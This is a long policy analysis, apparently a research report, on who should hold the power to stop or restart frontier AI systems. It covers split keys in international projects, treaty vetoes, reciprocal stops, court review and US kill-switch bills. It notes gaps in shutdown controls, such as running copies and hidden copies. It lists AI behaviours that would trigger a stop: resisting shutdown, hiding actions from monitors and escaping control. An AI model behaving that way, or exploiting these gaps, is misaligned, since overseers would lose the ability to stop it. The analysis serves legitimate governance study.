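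An American paper in the National Security Archive defended requiring unanimity to fire, while allowing looser rules for decisions such as production and deployment. It described the American veto as insurance that the United States would stay involved in Europe. The argument is somewhat persuasive for a shared AI system too, since a government that can block the decisions it fears most has less reason to leave.

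The allies had different hopes for how long the American veto would last. According to Time's *NATO Facts Without Flowers*, Under Secretary of State George Ball said the United States would keep its veto at first, but an executive body would eventually control the fleet. The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF* reported that the West German defence minister wanted the Americans to give up any special veto as soon as the force existed. West Germany was expected to pay 40 percent of the costs.

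Another dispute was whether America's control should be political or physical. According to a White House record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*, officials told Kennedy that the plan would require changes to the law on custody of warheads. They thought allies would find the force more attractive if the United States exercised its control "at the summit", as the other members would, rather than through an American with a key beside the missile, as under the Thor arrangement.

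A trial on an American ship, with half the crew drawn from six allied countries, went well and ran until December 1965. But France threatened to leave NATO if West Germany joined the force, Britain promoted an alternative plan, and President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to join in December 1964. Two years later NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, which let allies discuss nuclear policy but gave them no key. The voting rule was one of several reasons for the failure, so the episode doesn't prove that unanimity is unworkable.

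### Nine founders and an American majority

The most detailed plan for sharing the keys to a frontier AI system is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, so its gaps are unsurprising, but any similar treaty would have to fill them.

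The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and the other four are important to producing advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI, with half of its computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

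Each country's votes would be proportional to its ownership share. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the project's rules on AI training, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders.

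The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches at the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six would be needed to decrypt them.

| Who acts | What they could do |
|---|---|
| The United States alone | Win any ordinary vote and block any other decision put to a vote |
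| Any four founders | Block a major decision and refuse to decrypt the weights |
| Any six founders | Decrypt the weights, even if the United States is not among them |
| All founders except the United States | Decrypt the weights, but not win any vote |
| One founder's leader | Use the kill switches, though perhaps not alone |

Decryption depends only on how many countries agree, while voting also depends on their shares. Six allies could therefore unlock the weights against American wishes and perhaps run the model on their own half of the computers. It is unclear whether Forethought intended this. Conversely, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could prevent a restart even if all the Five Eyes countries wanted one. As with any split key, the arrangement does not affect a copy that is already running.

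#### How much the votes restrain the United States

With 52 percent, the United States needs another 14.7 percent to reach two-thirds. The other founders have just enough if they all agree. If their shares are equal and one of them refuses, the total is 65.1 percent, and the United States needs votes from the later members.

But companies can buy shares without getting votes. Suppose companies buy 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and the project counts only shares that carry votes. The United States then holds 52 of the 78 voting points, exactly two-thirds. Under the main proposal, it would still need the support of five other founders for a major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out that requirement, so under the treaty the United States could make every major decision alone.

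Stopping a running system isn't on either list of major decisions. The lists include when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, and a restart might count as a deployment. If it doesn't, stopping and restarting would both be ordinary decisions, which the United States would control. Forethought's overview of the series makes clear that the general intention was to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and have the United States run the project from day to day.

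#### Who may use the kill switches

The kill switches matter because the allies can't order a stop by voting. Forethought wants the switches as a guard against American defection, for example if the United States took over the data centres after the project had created artificial general intelligence. But the draft treaty doesn't mention kill switches, and the proposal doesn't specify whether one leader could act alone, whether one command would stop every site, or who could reverse it.

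If any one of the nine leaders could stop every site, then with the 1 percent error rate assumed earlier, at least one of them would wrongly stop the system in 8.6 percent of false alarms, or almost nine times a year if there were 100 false alarms a year. A leader could also threaten to use the switch during a quarrel about tariffs.

Requiring four of the nine founders to agree to a stop would fit the decryption rule better. Four founders can already prevent a restart by withholding their parts of the key, so the other five couldn't immediately undo the stop. Wrongful stops would almost disappear if the founders made mistakes independently, but five of them share intelligence, and one mistaken report could convince four of them at once.

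The proposal also does not make clear how a foreign switch would survive an American takeover. A government that had seized the buildings would presumably disconnect the switches first. The allies could turn off the computers on their own soil, but the United States would keep up to half of the project's computing power, which would probably be enough to run an existing model.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the main argument for accepting these complications. If the first project to build such a system became powerful enough to dominate the world, a single government in charge of it could turn into a dictatorship. If several governments shared control and one became authoritarian, the others could resist. This argument depends on the others having a practical means of resistance, which is the least clear part of the proposal.

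### Four other plans

Most other plans for international control contain even less detail about the switch. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose allowing advanced AI development only at a single, highly secure facility in a neutral location. If the consortium couldn't prove a model safe, it would stop building until it had new evidence. The paper gives no rule for how members would vote on these decisions, and it leaves aside the legal rules for enforcing the ban on everyone else.

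*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that a partnership of middle-sized powers build frontier models without the United States or China. It calls for "accountability without paralysis" but doesn't propose a rule for stopping or restarting them. To keep outsiders from holding an off-switch, it advises the partnership to avoid relying on computers in non-member countries, since a foreign host could cut off access if relations worsened.

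A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has a different aim. It would ban the largest training runs and monitor medium-sized ones. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored run in writing, at the site, before it could begin. If a model then showed worrying behaviour, an international technical body could pause its training until the body considered it safe to continue.

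MIRI's draft would give the United States and China each a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exception for pauses, so China could apparently cancel an order to pause a Chinese training run. The draft also lets people keep using existing models, so it would not stop a state-run system already in service. It focuses on training partly because controlling the use of models would require more intrusive measures.

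*Multi-sovereign deterrence* is a design that would let a minority of states use the off-switch. An international organisation would control most of the world's advanced computing power, and its members would have remote off-switches for the chips. Perhaps 30 percent of the members, or three countries in a group of nine, could use them by acting together. The low threshold is meant to prevent a majority from protecting a dangerous project. In extreme cases, a single country could also attack a data centre.

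| Plan | Who may stop | Who may restart | What could be used against an unwilling host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Founders' leaders, in an unspecified number | At least six of nine founders, if the weights are locked | Kill switches, locked weights, refusal to supply chips and equipment |
| MAGIC | The consortium, by an unspecified vote | The consortium, by an unspecified vote | Export controls on chips |
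| Oxford blueprint | Unspecified | Unspecified | Computers in several member countries |
| MIRI draft | The technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The technical body, subject to the same vetoes | Sanctions and, in the end, sabotage or force |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | About 30 percent of members | Unspecified for a collective shutdown | Remote off-switches, loss of computing power, force |

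If a minority of members can switch the system off, the rule for restarting it needs equal care. A restart would need the consent of more than 70 percent of members to avoid the tug-of-war described earlier, but a few determined states could then keep the system off permanently.

### Enforcing a stop against the host

A neutral host has less reason to take over a system than a great power does, but it still controls the roads, the electricity and the police. Spreading the computers over several countries limits what any one of them can seize, but it also gives intruders more sites to attack.

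Allies may have some economic power over the host. Forethought suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. This threat could persuade the United States to join a project and keep to its rules. Withholding supplies wouldn't immediately stop a system, because the chips already in the data centre would keep working.

An earlier version of MIRI's draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is more explicit about force. The draft, which is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows countries to sabotage AI projects, seize chips or attack data centres as a last resort. Countries should normally try measures such as sanctions first, and the parties would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation. A nuclear power would probably not keep that promise while missiles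 were hitting its territory. An attack could also lead to a war worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

Keys held by foreign governments are most likely to be used against a host that still wants its partners' money, chips or goodwill. They are much weaker against a host that has decided it can do without that support.

### The veto and the Iran snapback

A binding decision of the United Nations Security Council needs votes from nine of its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto it. The United States and China, which have the most capable AI systems, could therefore each block an order to stop their own. Forethought lists stalemate in the Security Council among the drawbacks of a project led by the UN.

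A veto blocks a decision, so it preserves whatever would happen without one. In October and November 2017, Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the mandate of the investigators who assigned blame for chemical attacks in Syria. The mandate had an end date, so the investigation closed. If the mandate had been permanent, Russia could not have ended the investigation with a veto.

The diplomats behind the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this feature deliberately. Resolution 2231 lifted the Council's earlier sanctions but included a *snapback*. If a country in the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

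France, Germany and Britain started the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

Russia and China refused to accept that they had. A similar dispute had broken out in 2020, when the United States tried to use the snapback two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members opposed the attempt, and the Council took no action. A snapback gets around a deadlocked vote, but governments must still agree on who may start it, and they must then carry out the result.

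A shared AI system could have a similar rule. Any founder could lodge a complaint, and the system would stop after a fixed period unless six of the nine founders voted to keep it running. For an AI system, 30 days would usually be far too long, and a few hours might be better. The founders would also have to settle in advance whether a country that had stopped paying its share could still complain. If the rule existed only on paper, the host could reject the complaint as invalid and leave the computers on, as Russia and China rejected the return of sanctions.

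MIRI's two drafts show how hard it is to avoid vetoes altogether. The earlier one has a 15-seat council that includes the Security Council's five permanent members, gives none of them a veto, and would decide most matters by simple majority. In the November 2025 draft, the council begins with only the United States and China, and each has a veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the conference version of the newer draft, explains the change on the grounds that no agreement would work without those two countries.

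The default for medium-sized training runs also changed. Under the earlier draft, a run could go ahead if the international agency hadn't replied within 30 days, although the agency could ask for more time. The newer draft requires written approval from both countries' inspectors, so either country can block a run by not responding.

### When a rival's system is still running

Allies may disagree about whether to shut a system down, but rivals have a further reason to refuse. A government may accept that its system is dangerous and still leave it on because a rival's system is running.

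Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more capable AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses about the development of new models. Stopping an existing system for an hour to examine it would hardly affect the race, except during a military crisis.

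Simple arithmetic shows when a rival's behaviour should matter. Let h be the expected harm from leaving a state's system on for another day. Let a be the loss from switching it off while the rival's system is running, and b the loss from switching it off while the rival's is also off. Suppose a is 8 and b is 2.

- If h is 10, the state should stop its system whatever the rival does.
- If h is 5, it should stop only if the rival stops.
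- If h is 1, it should keep running in both cases.

A *reciprocal stop*, in which each state stops because the other does, helps in the middle case. If a state's system is attacking that state's hospitals, waiting for a rival to agree before stopping it would be a mistake.

The value of b includes any lead the state gives up by not cheating. If the state would gain a great advantage by secretly running its system while its rival's is off, b could rise from 2 to 12, and the state would be tempted to break its promise even when h is 10. Inspections reduce this temptation by making it less likely that the state could cheat for long.

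### What a reciprocal stop would need

The two states would first have to agree on which systems to stop. A ban on running any frontier system would be simple to describe, but it would cover air defences, which neither side would readily switch off. If they exempted some defensive systems, each would suspect the other of moving its most useful models into the exempt category. Research systems are easier to start with, since nobody's safety depends on them from hour to hour.

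They would also need a rule for who can call a stop. If either side could call one at any time, the side that depended less on AI could do it to hurt the other. A yearly limit on calls would help. MIRI's earlier draft similarly limits inspections of suspicious sites to 20 a year in any one country, unless the council changes the number.

#### Switching off in steps

Neither state will want to shut down first, so both could shut down a tenth of their computing power at a time and check each step before taking the next. If one side cheated, the other would have shut down at most one extra tenth by the time it noticed. Ten steps of two hours each would take 20 hours, which is acceptable for a planned pause but too slow for an attack in progress.

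The governments would need a direct line that didn't run through either AI system, and people on duty to answer it. If Cross's memory of 1962 was right, even close allies can fail at this.

#### Checking that the machines are off

It is easier to confirm that a data centre is off than to find out what it is computing, because an idle site uses little electricity and gives off little heat. The earlier draft therefore requires the owner to switch off chips when inspectors can't be sure what they are doing, and requires inspectors or other approved methods to confirm continually that the chips stay off. Inspectors could measure power, heat and network traffic, and use cameras that reveal tampering. This also suits classified systems, because a power meter reveals much less than access to the software would.

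Partial stops are harder to check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be doing unreported work. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is doing.

#### Looking for hidden copies

A state could let inspectors watch its official data centre shut down while a copy of the model ran somewhere else. Inspectors would therefore need a reliable inventory of chips and the right to visit undeclared sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require states to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors should be able to reach each declared site within about 12 hours of landing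 at an international airport.

Reciprocal stops are better at slowing an arms race than at ending an emergency. The earlier draft gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspicious site. That is reasonable during a pause of several months, since a hidden project would have little time to get ahead. But a hidden system that could already attack other countries' networks could do great damage in that time.

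#### Switching on again

If both states had to approve a restart, each would have a veto over the other's system. This would be the Thor arrangement with an enemy instead of an ally, and few governments would accept it for anything important to their defence. If either state could restart without warning, the stop would last only until the more nervous one restarted its system.

A notice period is a possible compromise. A state that wanted to restart its system would have to announce it, say, 72 hours ahead, and its inspectors would stay in the rival's data centres until the notice period ended. The rival could use those hours to offer new evidence, ask for an extension or prepare to restart its own system at the same time. Neither state could keep the other's system switched off indefinitely or restart its own without warning.

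## Courts that authorise or review a stop

A state that won't give foreign governments a key to its AI system can give one to its own judges. A minister can't usually dismiss a judge for an unwelcome ruling, so a court is a natural check on a government that misuses its system. A court looks much less suitable when the system itself has started attacking hospitals and must be stopped immediately, at any hour.

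Lawmakers can involve a court before or after the stop. Under *prior approval*, an official who wants to stop the system must persuade a judge first. Under *later review*, the official stops it at once, and a judge may then cancel the order.

### What happens while the judge is deciding

Suppose the official and the judge each make mistakes at the rates assumed earlier, 10 percent in real emergencies and 1 percent in false alarms. With prior approval, both must agree to a stop, so the system keeps running in 19 percent of emergencies. With later review, the official stops the system in 90 percent of emergencies and the judge wrongly cancels a tenth of those orders, so it again ends up running in 19 percent. Under either arrangement, a wrongful stop survives in 0.01 percent of false alarms, provided somebody always asks for a review when approval isn't required in advance.

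The two arrangements differ only while the judge is deciding, when the system stays on under prior approval and off under later review. If there are 100 false alarms for every emergency, the official will order about 10 needless stops for every 9 justified ones. Later review is then better if running a dangerous system for an hour does more than about 1.1 times the harm of leaving a harmless one idle for an hour. Most systems would easily meet that condition, though an air defence system during a raid might not.

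For a restart, prior approval is the cautious choice, because the system stays off while the judge considers the evidence.

### Two American drafts

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, relies on review after a stop is ordered. The homeland security secretary, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model's concealment of its actions from a monitor, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The secretary may then order any proportionate measure, from suspending one account to a complete shutdown.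 A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to $20 million a day.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force meanwhile, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no end date for the order, so a wrongful stop could last for months unless the judges suspended it while they heard the case.

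Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require a court's approval before a model is suspended. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
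|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | The homeland security secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What the government must establish | A covered incident has already occurred | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Which dangers count | Mostly a model acting against its developer's or operator's intentions | A bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control |
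| If the decision-maker never replies | The stop continues | The model stays available |

The thresholds leave different gaps. Under the Act, the secretary can't act on a model that could help someone build a bioweapon but hasn't yet been involved in an incident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026), presents the bill as an answer to the June order against Fable and Mythos. But the evidence in June was a jailbreak, and a demonstration of one probably wouldn't count as a covered incident. The press release also cites the attack on Hugging Face. The bill excludes anything that happens within structured testing, so lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion still applied once OpenAI's agents had left their test environment.

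Anthropic's draft lets the government act before anyone is hurt, but the government has to prove a great deal first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators who test the models. The court would also have to weigh the harm a stop would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, but a company's lawyers could point to the omission.

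Hashim attributes these hurdles to the company's experience of "a capricious executive branch", which is plausible given the June order. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* publicly supports a government power to block dangerous models. After the leak, the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. It has not promised to remove the need for a court's approval.

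In September, Senate negotiators were discussing something closer to court review after the government acts. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that under the proposal the government could block a model's release and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. A bill from Senator John Kennedy, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch but leave its use to the companies, so there would be no government order for a court to review. On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

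### Why a government's own system falls outside the Act

The Act applies to an organisation that operates an expensive AI system, makes it available to a third party and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. In *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to limit the Act mainly to large developers. An intelligence agency that runs a model on its own servers for its own analysts earns no revenue from it and has no outside customers. The bill also exempts systems used only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider national security capabilities, among other factors, but that exemption would presumably remain.

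A contractor could be covered if, for example, it hosts a classified copy of its model for the defence ministry and earns billions from selling the same model to the public. Such a company would seem to meet all three conditions, so the homeland security secretary could order it to shut down the classified copy. In practice, the defence secretary would object, and the president would settle the dispute before it reached a court.

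Even a wider definition of who is covered would not deal with misuse. Apart from interference with a shutdown instruction, the covered incidents all involve a model doing something that its developer or operator didn't intend or know about. If a system spied on the opposition on its operator's instructions, that would not be a covered incident.

Under the bill's appeal procedure, a company can ask the D.C. Circuit to cancel a stop, but nobody can challenge the secretary's refusal to order one. Under Anthropic's draft, the court can't act until the Commerce Department petitions it. Both drafts use courts to guard against wrongful stops. For a state-run system, it may be more important to have a court that can act when the government wants to keep the system on.

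Anthropic (2026) used a slightly different test in the policy framework it published in June. A developer would be covered if its models needed more than 10^25 computing operations to train and it either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A state laboratory could easily meet the spending threshold, although Anthropic doesn't appear to have written the framework with state laboratories in mind.

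### Judges who approve secret surveillance

Courts already supervise some secret government work. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant to intercept someone's messages normally takes effect only after a *judicial commissioner*, a current or former senior judge, approves it. This arrangement is called the *double lock*. The commissioner reviews the minister's reasons for thinking the warrant necessary and proportionate, using the principles that courts apply to other official decisions. If a commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head of the commissioners to decide.

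An urgent warrant takes effect as soon as the minister issues it. A judicial commissioner must approve or refuse it by the end of the third working day after that, and a refusal cancels it. If the minister issues the warrant on the Friday before a long weekend, surveillance can continue until the following Thursday without a judge's approval.

The United States has had a special court for such decisions since 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Its emergency rule lets the attorney general start surveillance at once, as long as the government tells a judge immediately and submits an application within seven days. Congress originally allowed 24 hours, then extended the limit to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. The time limit in an emergency rule for an AI system might be extended in the same way.

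Both arrangements concern permission to start something intrusive, so they are a closer model for restarting an AI system, or widening what it may do, than for stopping it. For example, a government could restart a vital system in an emergency, but would have to switch it off again unless a judge approved the restart within three days.

The judges seldom refuse an application. British commissioners turn down very few of the thousands they receive each year. The American court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, or about one in 3,000. Critics called the court a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in 2013 that over three months the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of the matters before it. Later statistics partly support him. In 2017 the court denied 26 of 1,614 applications in full, but it modified or partly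 denied another 441, or 27 percent.

A judge who hears only one side still depends on that side's honesty. Four different judges approved successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. Using four judges added little protection because the FBI had given them all much the same faulty information, so a common cause could mislead them all.

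### Court orders to end a strike

Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, if a strike or lockout threatens national health or safety, the US president can appoint a board of inquiry. After the board reports, the attorney general can ask a federal court to order people back to work. The judge must first find that the dispute affects all or a substantial part of an industry and would endanger national health or safety. The order lasts at most about 80 days, while the two sides negotiate.

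A court can give prior approval quickly. On 8 October 2002, after employers had locked out dockworkers at 29 West Coast ports for more than a week, President Bush's lawyers asked for an order under the Taft-Hartley Act to reopen the ports and got it the same day. Presidents have started this procedure about three dozen times since 1947, and courts have usually granted the order when asked.

In 1978, striking coal miners largely ignored a temporary court order, and the judge declined to extend it. A court order works only if the people it addresses obey it or the government enforces it. A minister who ignored an order to stop an AI system would pose a harder problem than the miners did, because the government would be disobeying an order it was expected to enforce.

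Taft-Hartley orders reverse a stoppage, so they could also be a model for restarting a system that hospitals or armed forces need. A judge could allow the system to run for 80 days while investigators finished their work, after which the permission would end.

### Three weeks in March 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how fast a court can act against the executive. Axios reported that the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March 2026. Anthropic argued in court that the designation violated procurement law and its freedom of speech, and that it was losing business every day. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction that paused the designation while the case continued.

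Three weeks is fast for a lawsuit, and the conditions were favourable. The company had money, good lawyers and an obvious injury, and the dispute was public. Four leading senators from both parties had already warned against such a label "without credible evidence", according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

Even so, this would often be too slow for an off-switch. The June order against Fable lasted 18 days, so a court working at the same pace would have ruled after the commerce secretary withdrew the order. An AI system attacking other networks could do most of its damage in the first few hours.

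The injunction also did not stop the Pentagon from preparing to move its classified AI work to other suppliers. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the government kept defending the designation in court while other officials worked to expand access to the company's Mythos model.

The case does suggest that judges can handle some AI disputes without much technical knowledge. Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service is Not Governance at All* (2026) describes Lin's scepticism as classic administrative law. She could rule on whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully without deciding how Claude would behave in a weapon.

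### When the state runs the system

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes that the Anthropic dispute has intensified a debate about how the law should constrain the executive's own use of AI. Much of that debate is about which uses to permit, but it is also unclear how a forbidden use of a classified system would come before a judge.

#### Who may sue

An American federal court will hear a case only from someone who can show a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four because the challengers couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their communications. Two years later, an appeals court in New York ruled against another programme, the mass collection of telephone records. The plaintiffs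 could show that it affected them because Edward Snowden had leaked a secret order to their telephone company.

People harmed by a secret AI system might never learn of it. Congress couldn't easily solve this by letting anyone sue, because the Supreme Court reads the Constitution as requiring plaintiffs to show an injury. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, by contrast, hears complaints about surveillance from people who can't prove that anyone watched them.

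Another solution is to make the government the applicant. If a state-run system needed a judge's permission to operate, and that permission expired after 30 days unless renewed, the operator would have to go to court whether or not an outsider had discovered an injury. The surveillance court gets its cases this way, though its record suggests that judges would nearly always renew the permission, perhaps after asking for changes.

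#### How to test secret evidence

A government may refuse to show the court its evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court accepted the government's claim that releasing the report would endanger military secrets, and no judge read it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about secret equipment. Courts rejected the families' later claim that the government had committed fraud, but the case is a good argument for having a judge read the evidence a government wants to withhold.

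The British tribunal can also assume that the complainant's allegations are true, decide in public whether such conduct would be lawful, and then examine the real facts in secret. A court using this method could rule on whether a ministry may use a model to profile journalists, and the ministry would not have to confirm that the model existed.

With an AI system, a judge would also need the copy of the logs held outside the chain of command, and an expert with clearance to read them. If the model had helped prepare the evidence, somebody would have to check that it hadn't altered any of it.

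#### Who argues the other side

In some secret British cases, a *special advocate* with security clearance represents the interests of the person excluded from the hearing. The advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person after seeing the secret evidence. Since 2015 the American surveillance court has been able to call on a panel of outside lawyers and experts. It normally appoints one of them when an application raises a new or significant legal question, but routine applications still go unopposed.

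If a minister wants to stop an AI system, the agency that uses it may argue at the hearing for leaving it on, but only as far as the minister allows. If the government wants to keep the system running, nobody at the hearing has a reason to argue for a stop. A standing advocate could argue whichever side is missing. The advocate would need access to the engineers as well as the logs, because a junior engineer may know about a problem that nobody wrote down.

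#### Whether a court can stop the government

Courts have ordered governments to stop. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful, and Truman returned the mills the same day. In Britain, *M v Home Office* (1993) established that judges can issue injunctions against ministers. The home secretary was in contempt of court for failing to obey a judge's order to bring back an asylum seeker.

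Judges have been much more reluctant to interfere with military operations. In July 1973 a federal judge in New York ordered an end to the American bombing of Cambodia. An appeals court suspended the order before it took effect. Justice William Douglas revived it on 4 August, but the other members of the Supreme Court overruled him within hours. The bombing ended on 15 August, the date Congress had set for cutting off its funding.

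A closer comparison is the case over the navy's sonar exercises off California, which can harm whales. A lower court had ordered the navy to turn off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court removed that condition, largely because senior officers said it would damage their training. Judges who defer to officers about a training exercise will probably also do so when generals say they can't defend the country without a particular AI system.

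Congress could strengthen the court's position by defining in statute exactly when a state-run system must stop. The judge would then be enforcing a law, which is much easier to defend than overruling a general on strategy.

### The case that judges are too slow and know too little

Two common objections to giving judges a key are that they act too slowly and don't understand AI. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking a serious alert might run out before a court has found out which judge is on duty.

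Emergency judges can do better than that, but appeals often cause more delay than the first hearing does.

| Dispute | First order against the activity | When the order took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of the steel mills, 8 April 1952 | 29 April | 2 June, after an appeal |
| Steel strike, autumn 1959 | 21 October | 7 November, after an appeal |
| Bombing of Cambodia, summer 1973 | 25 July | Never, apart from a few hours on paper |
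| Lockout at West Coast ports, autumn 2002 | 8 October | The ports reopened on 9 October |

In the steel disputes and the Cambodian case, a higher court let the disputed activity continue while it considered the appeal. A law for AI systems would have to specify whether a system may run during an appeal, as well as before the first ruling. Otherwise, even if a judge ordered a dangerous system off in an hour, an appeals court could allow it to run for another month.

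Reviewing a stop afterwards largely resolves the complaint about speed, because the duty officer stops the system and the judge then has a few days to decide whether it should stay off. This works less well for systems that people depend on, since a hospital may not be able to wait three working days. For such systems, the judge could decide within hours whether a limited service should resume and make the full decision later.

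The complaint about expertise is stronger when the question is technical than when it is legal. Specialists may disagree about whether a model's latest actions amount to an attempted escape. Anthropic's draft would demand the most of judges here, because they would have to decide for themselves, without deferring to anyone, whether a catastrophe was imminent. The double lock demands less, because the commissioner asks whether the minister had good reasons. British commissioners can also consult a technology advisory panel. Whether a government may use its system against opposition politicians is a legal question, which judges are better qualified to answer than engineers.

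Under modest review, a judge who isn't sure about the technology may accept whatever the official says, in which case the second keyholder adds almost nothing. Judges might also uphold weakly justified stops for fear of being blamed if they cancelled one and a disaster followed. An end date would help, as it does under the Taft-Hartley Act. If every stop lapsed after, say, two weeks unless the government returned with new evidence, a judge could uphold the first order out of caution and still ask for better reasons the second time. A research model that nobody depends on could instead stay off until the government justified a restart.

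## Capture of the people who hold the switch

A captured keyholder serves someone else, sometimes without realising it, while the written rules stay the same. A judge who upholds a weak stop order out of caution is not captured, because the judge is still trying to do the job.

If any k of n keyholders can stop a system, someone must capture k of them to stop it, or n − k + 1 to keep it running, because the remaining k − 1 are too few to order a stop.

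| Rule for a stop | Captures needed to keep the system running | Captures needed to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 3 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 1 | 3 |
| Two of five | 4 | 2 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |

A low threshold protects better against a leader who won't switch the system off, but it also makes it easier for an enemy to shut down a country's defences. The table applies only if the captor has to win over each keyholder separately, and a leader who can dismiss them all could replace them within hours.

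### A leader who appoints loyal keyholders

A leader can capture a board by filling vacancies or creating them, without bribing or threatening anyone. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democrats on the five-member Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he gave no cause. ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a broader campaign to remove perceived liberals from independent agencies and replace them with loyalists. Supporters reply that an elected president should be able to choose the people who exercise his power. Whether or not these firings were justified, the same method would work on a board that holds an off-switch.

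A leader can pick loyal keyholders who sincerely believe that using the system against the opposition is lawful and necessary. They would pass any background check and could give written reasons for every decision.

### An agency that can't do without the system

A keyholder may also refuse to stop a system because their own department relies on it. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, broke the legal rules on reviewing and deleting data it had obtained under warrants. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal found serious failings from late 2014 onwards. The Home Office, which handled the warrants, failed to make adequate enquiries from December 2016. MI5 did not tell the independent commissioner until February 2019, and then only in what the tribunal called "unilluminating terms".

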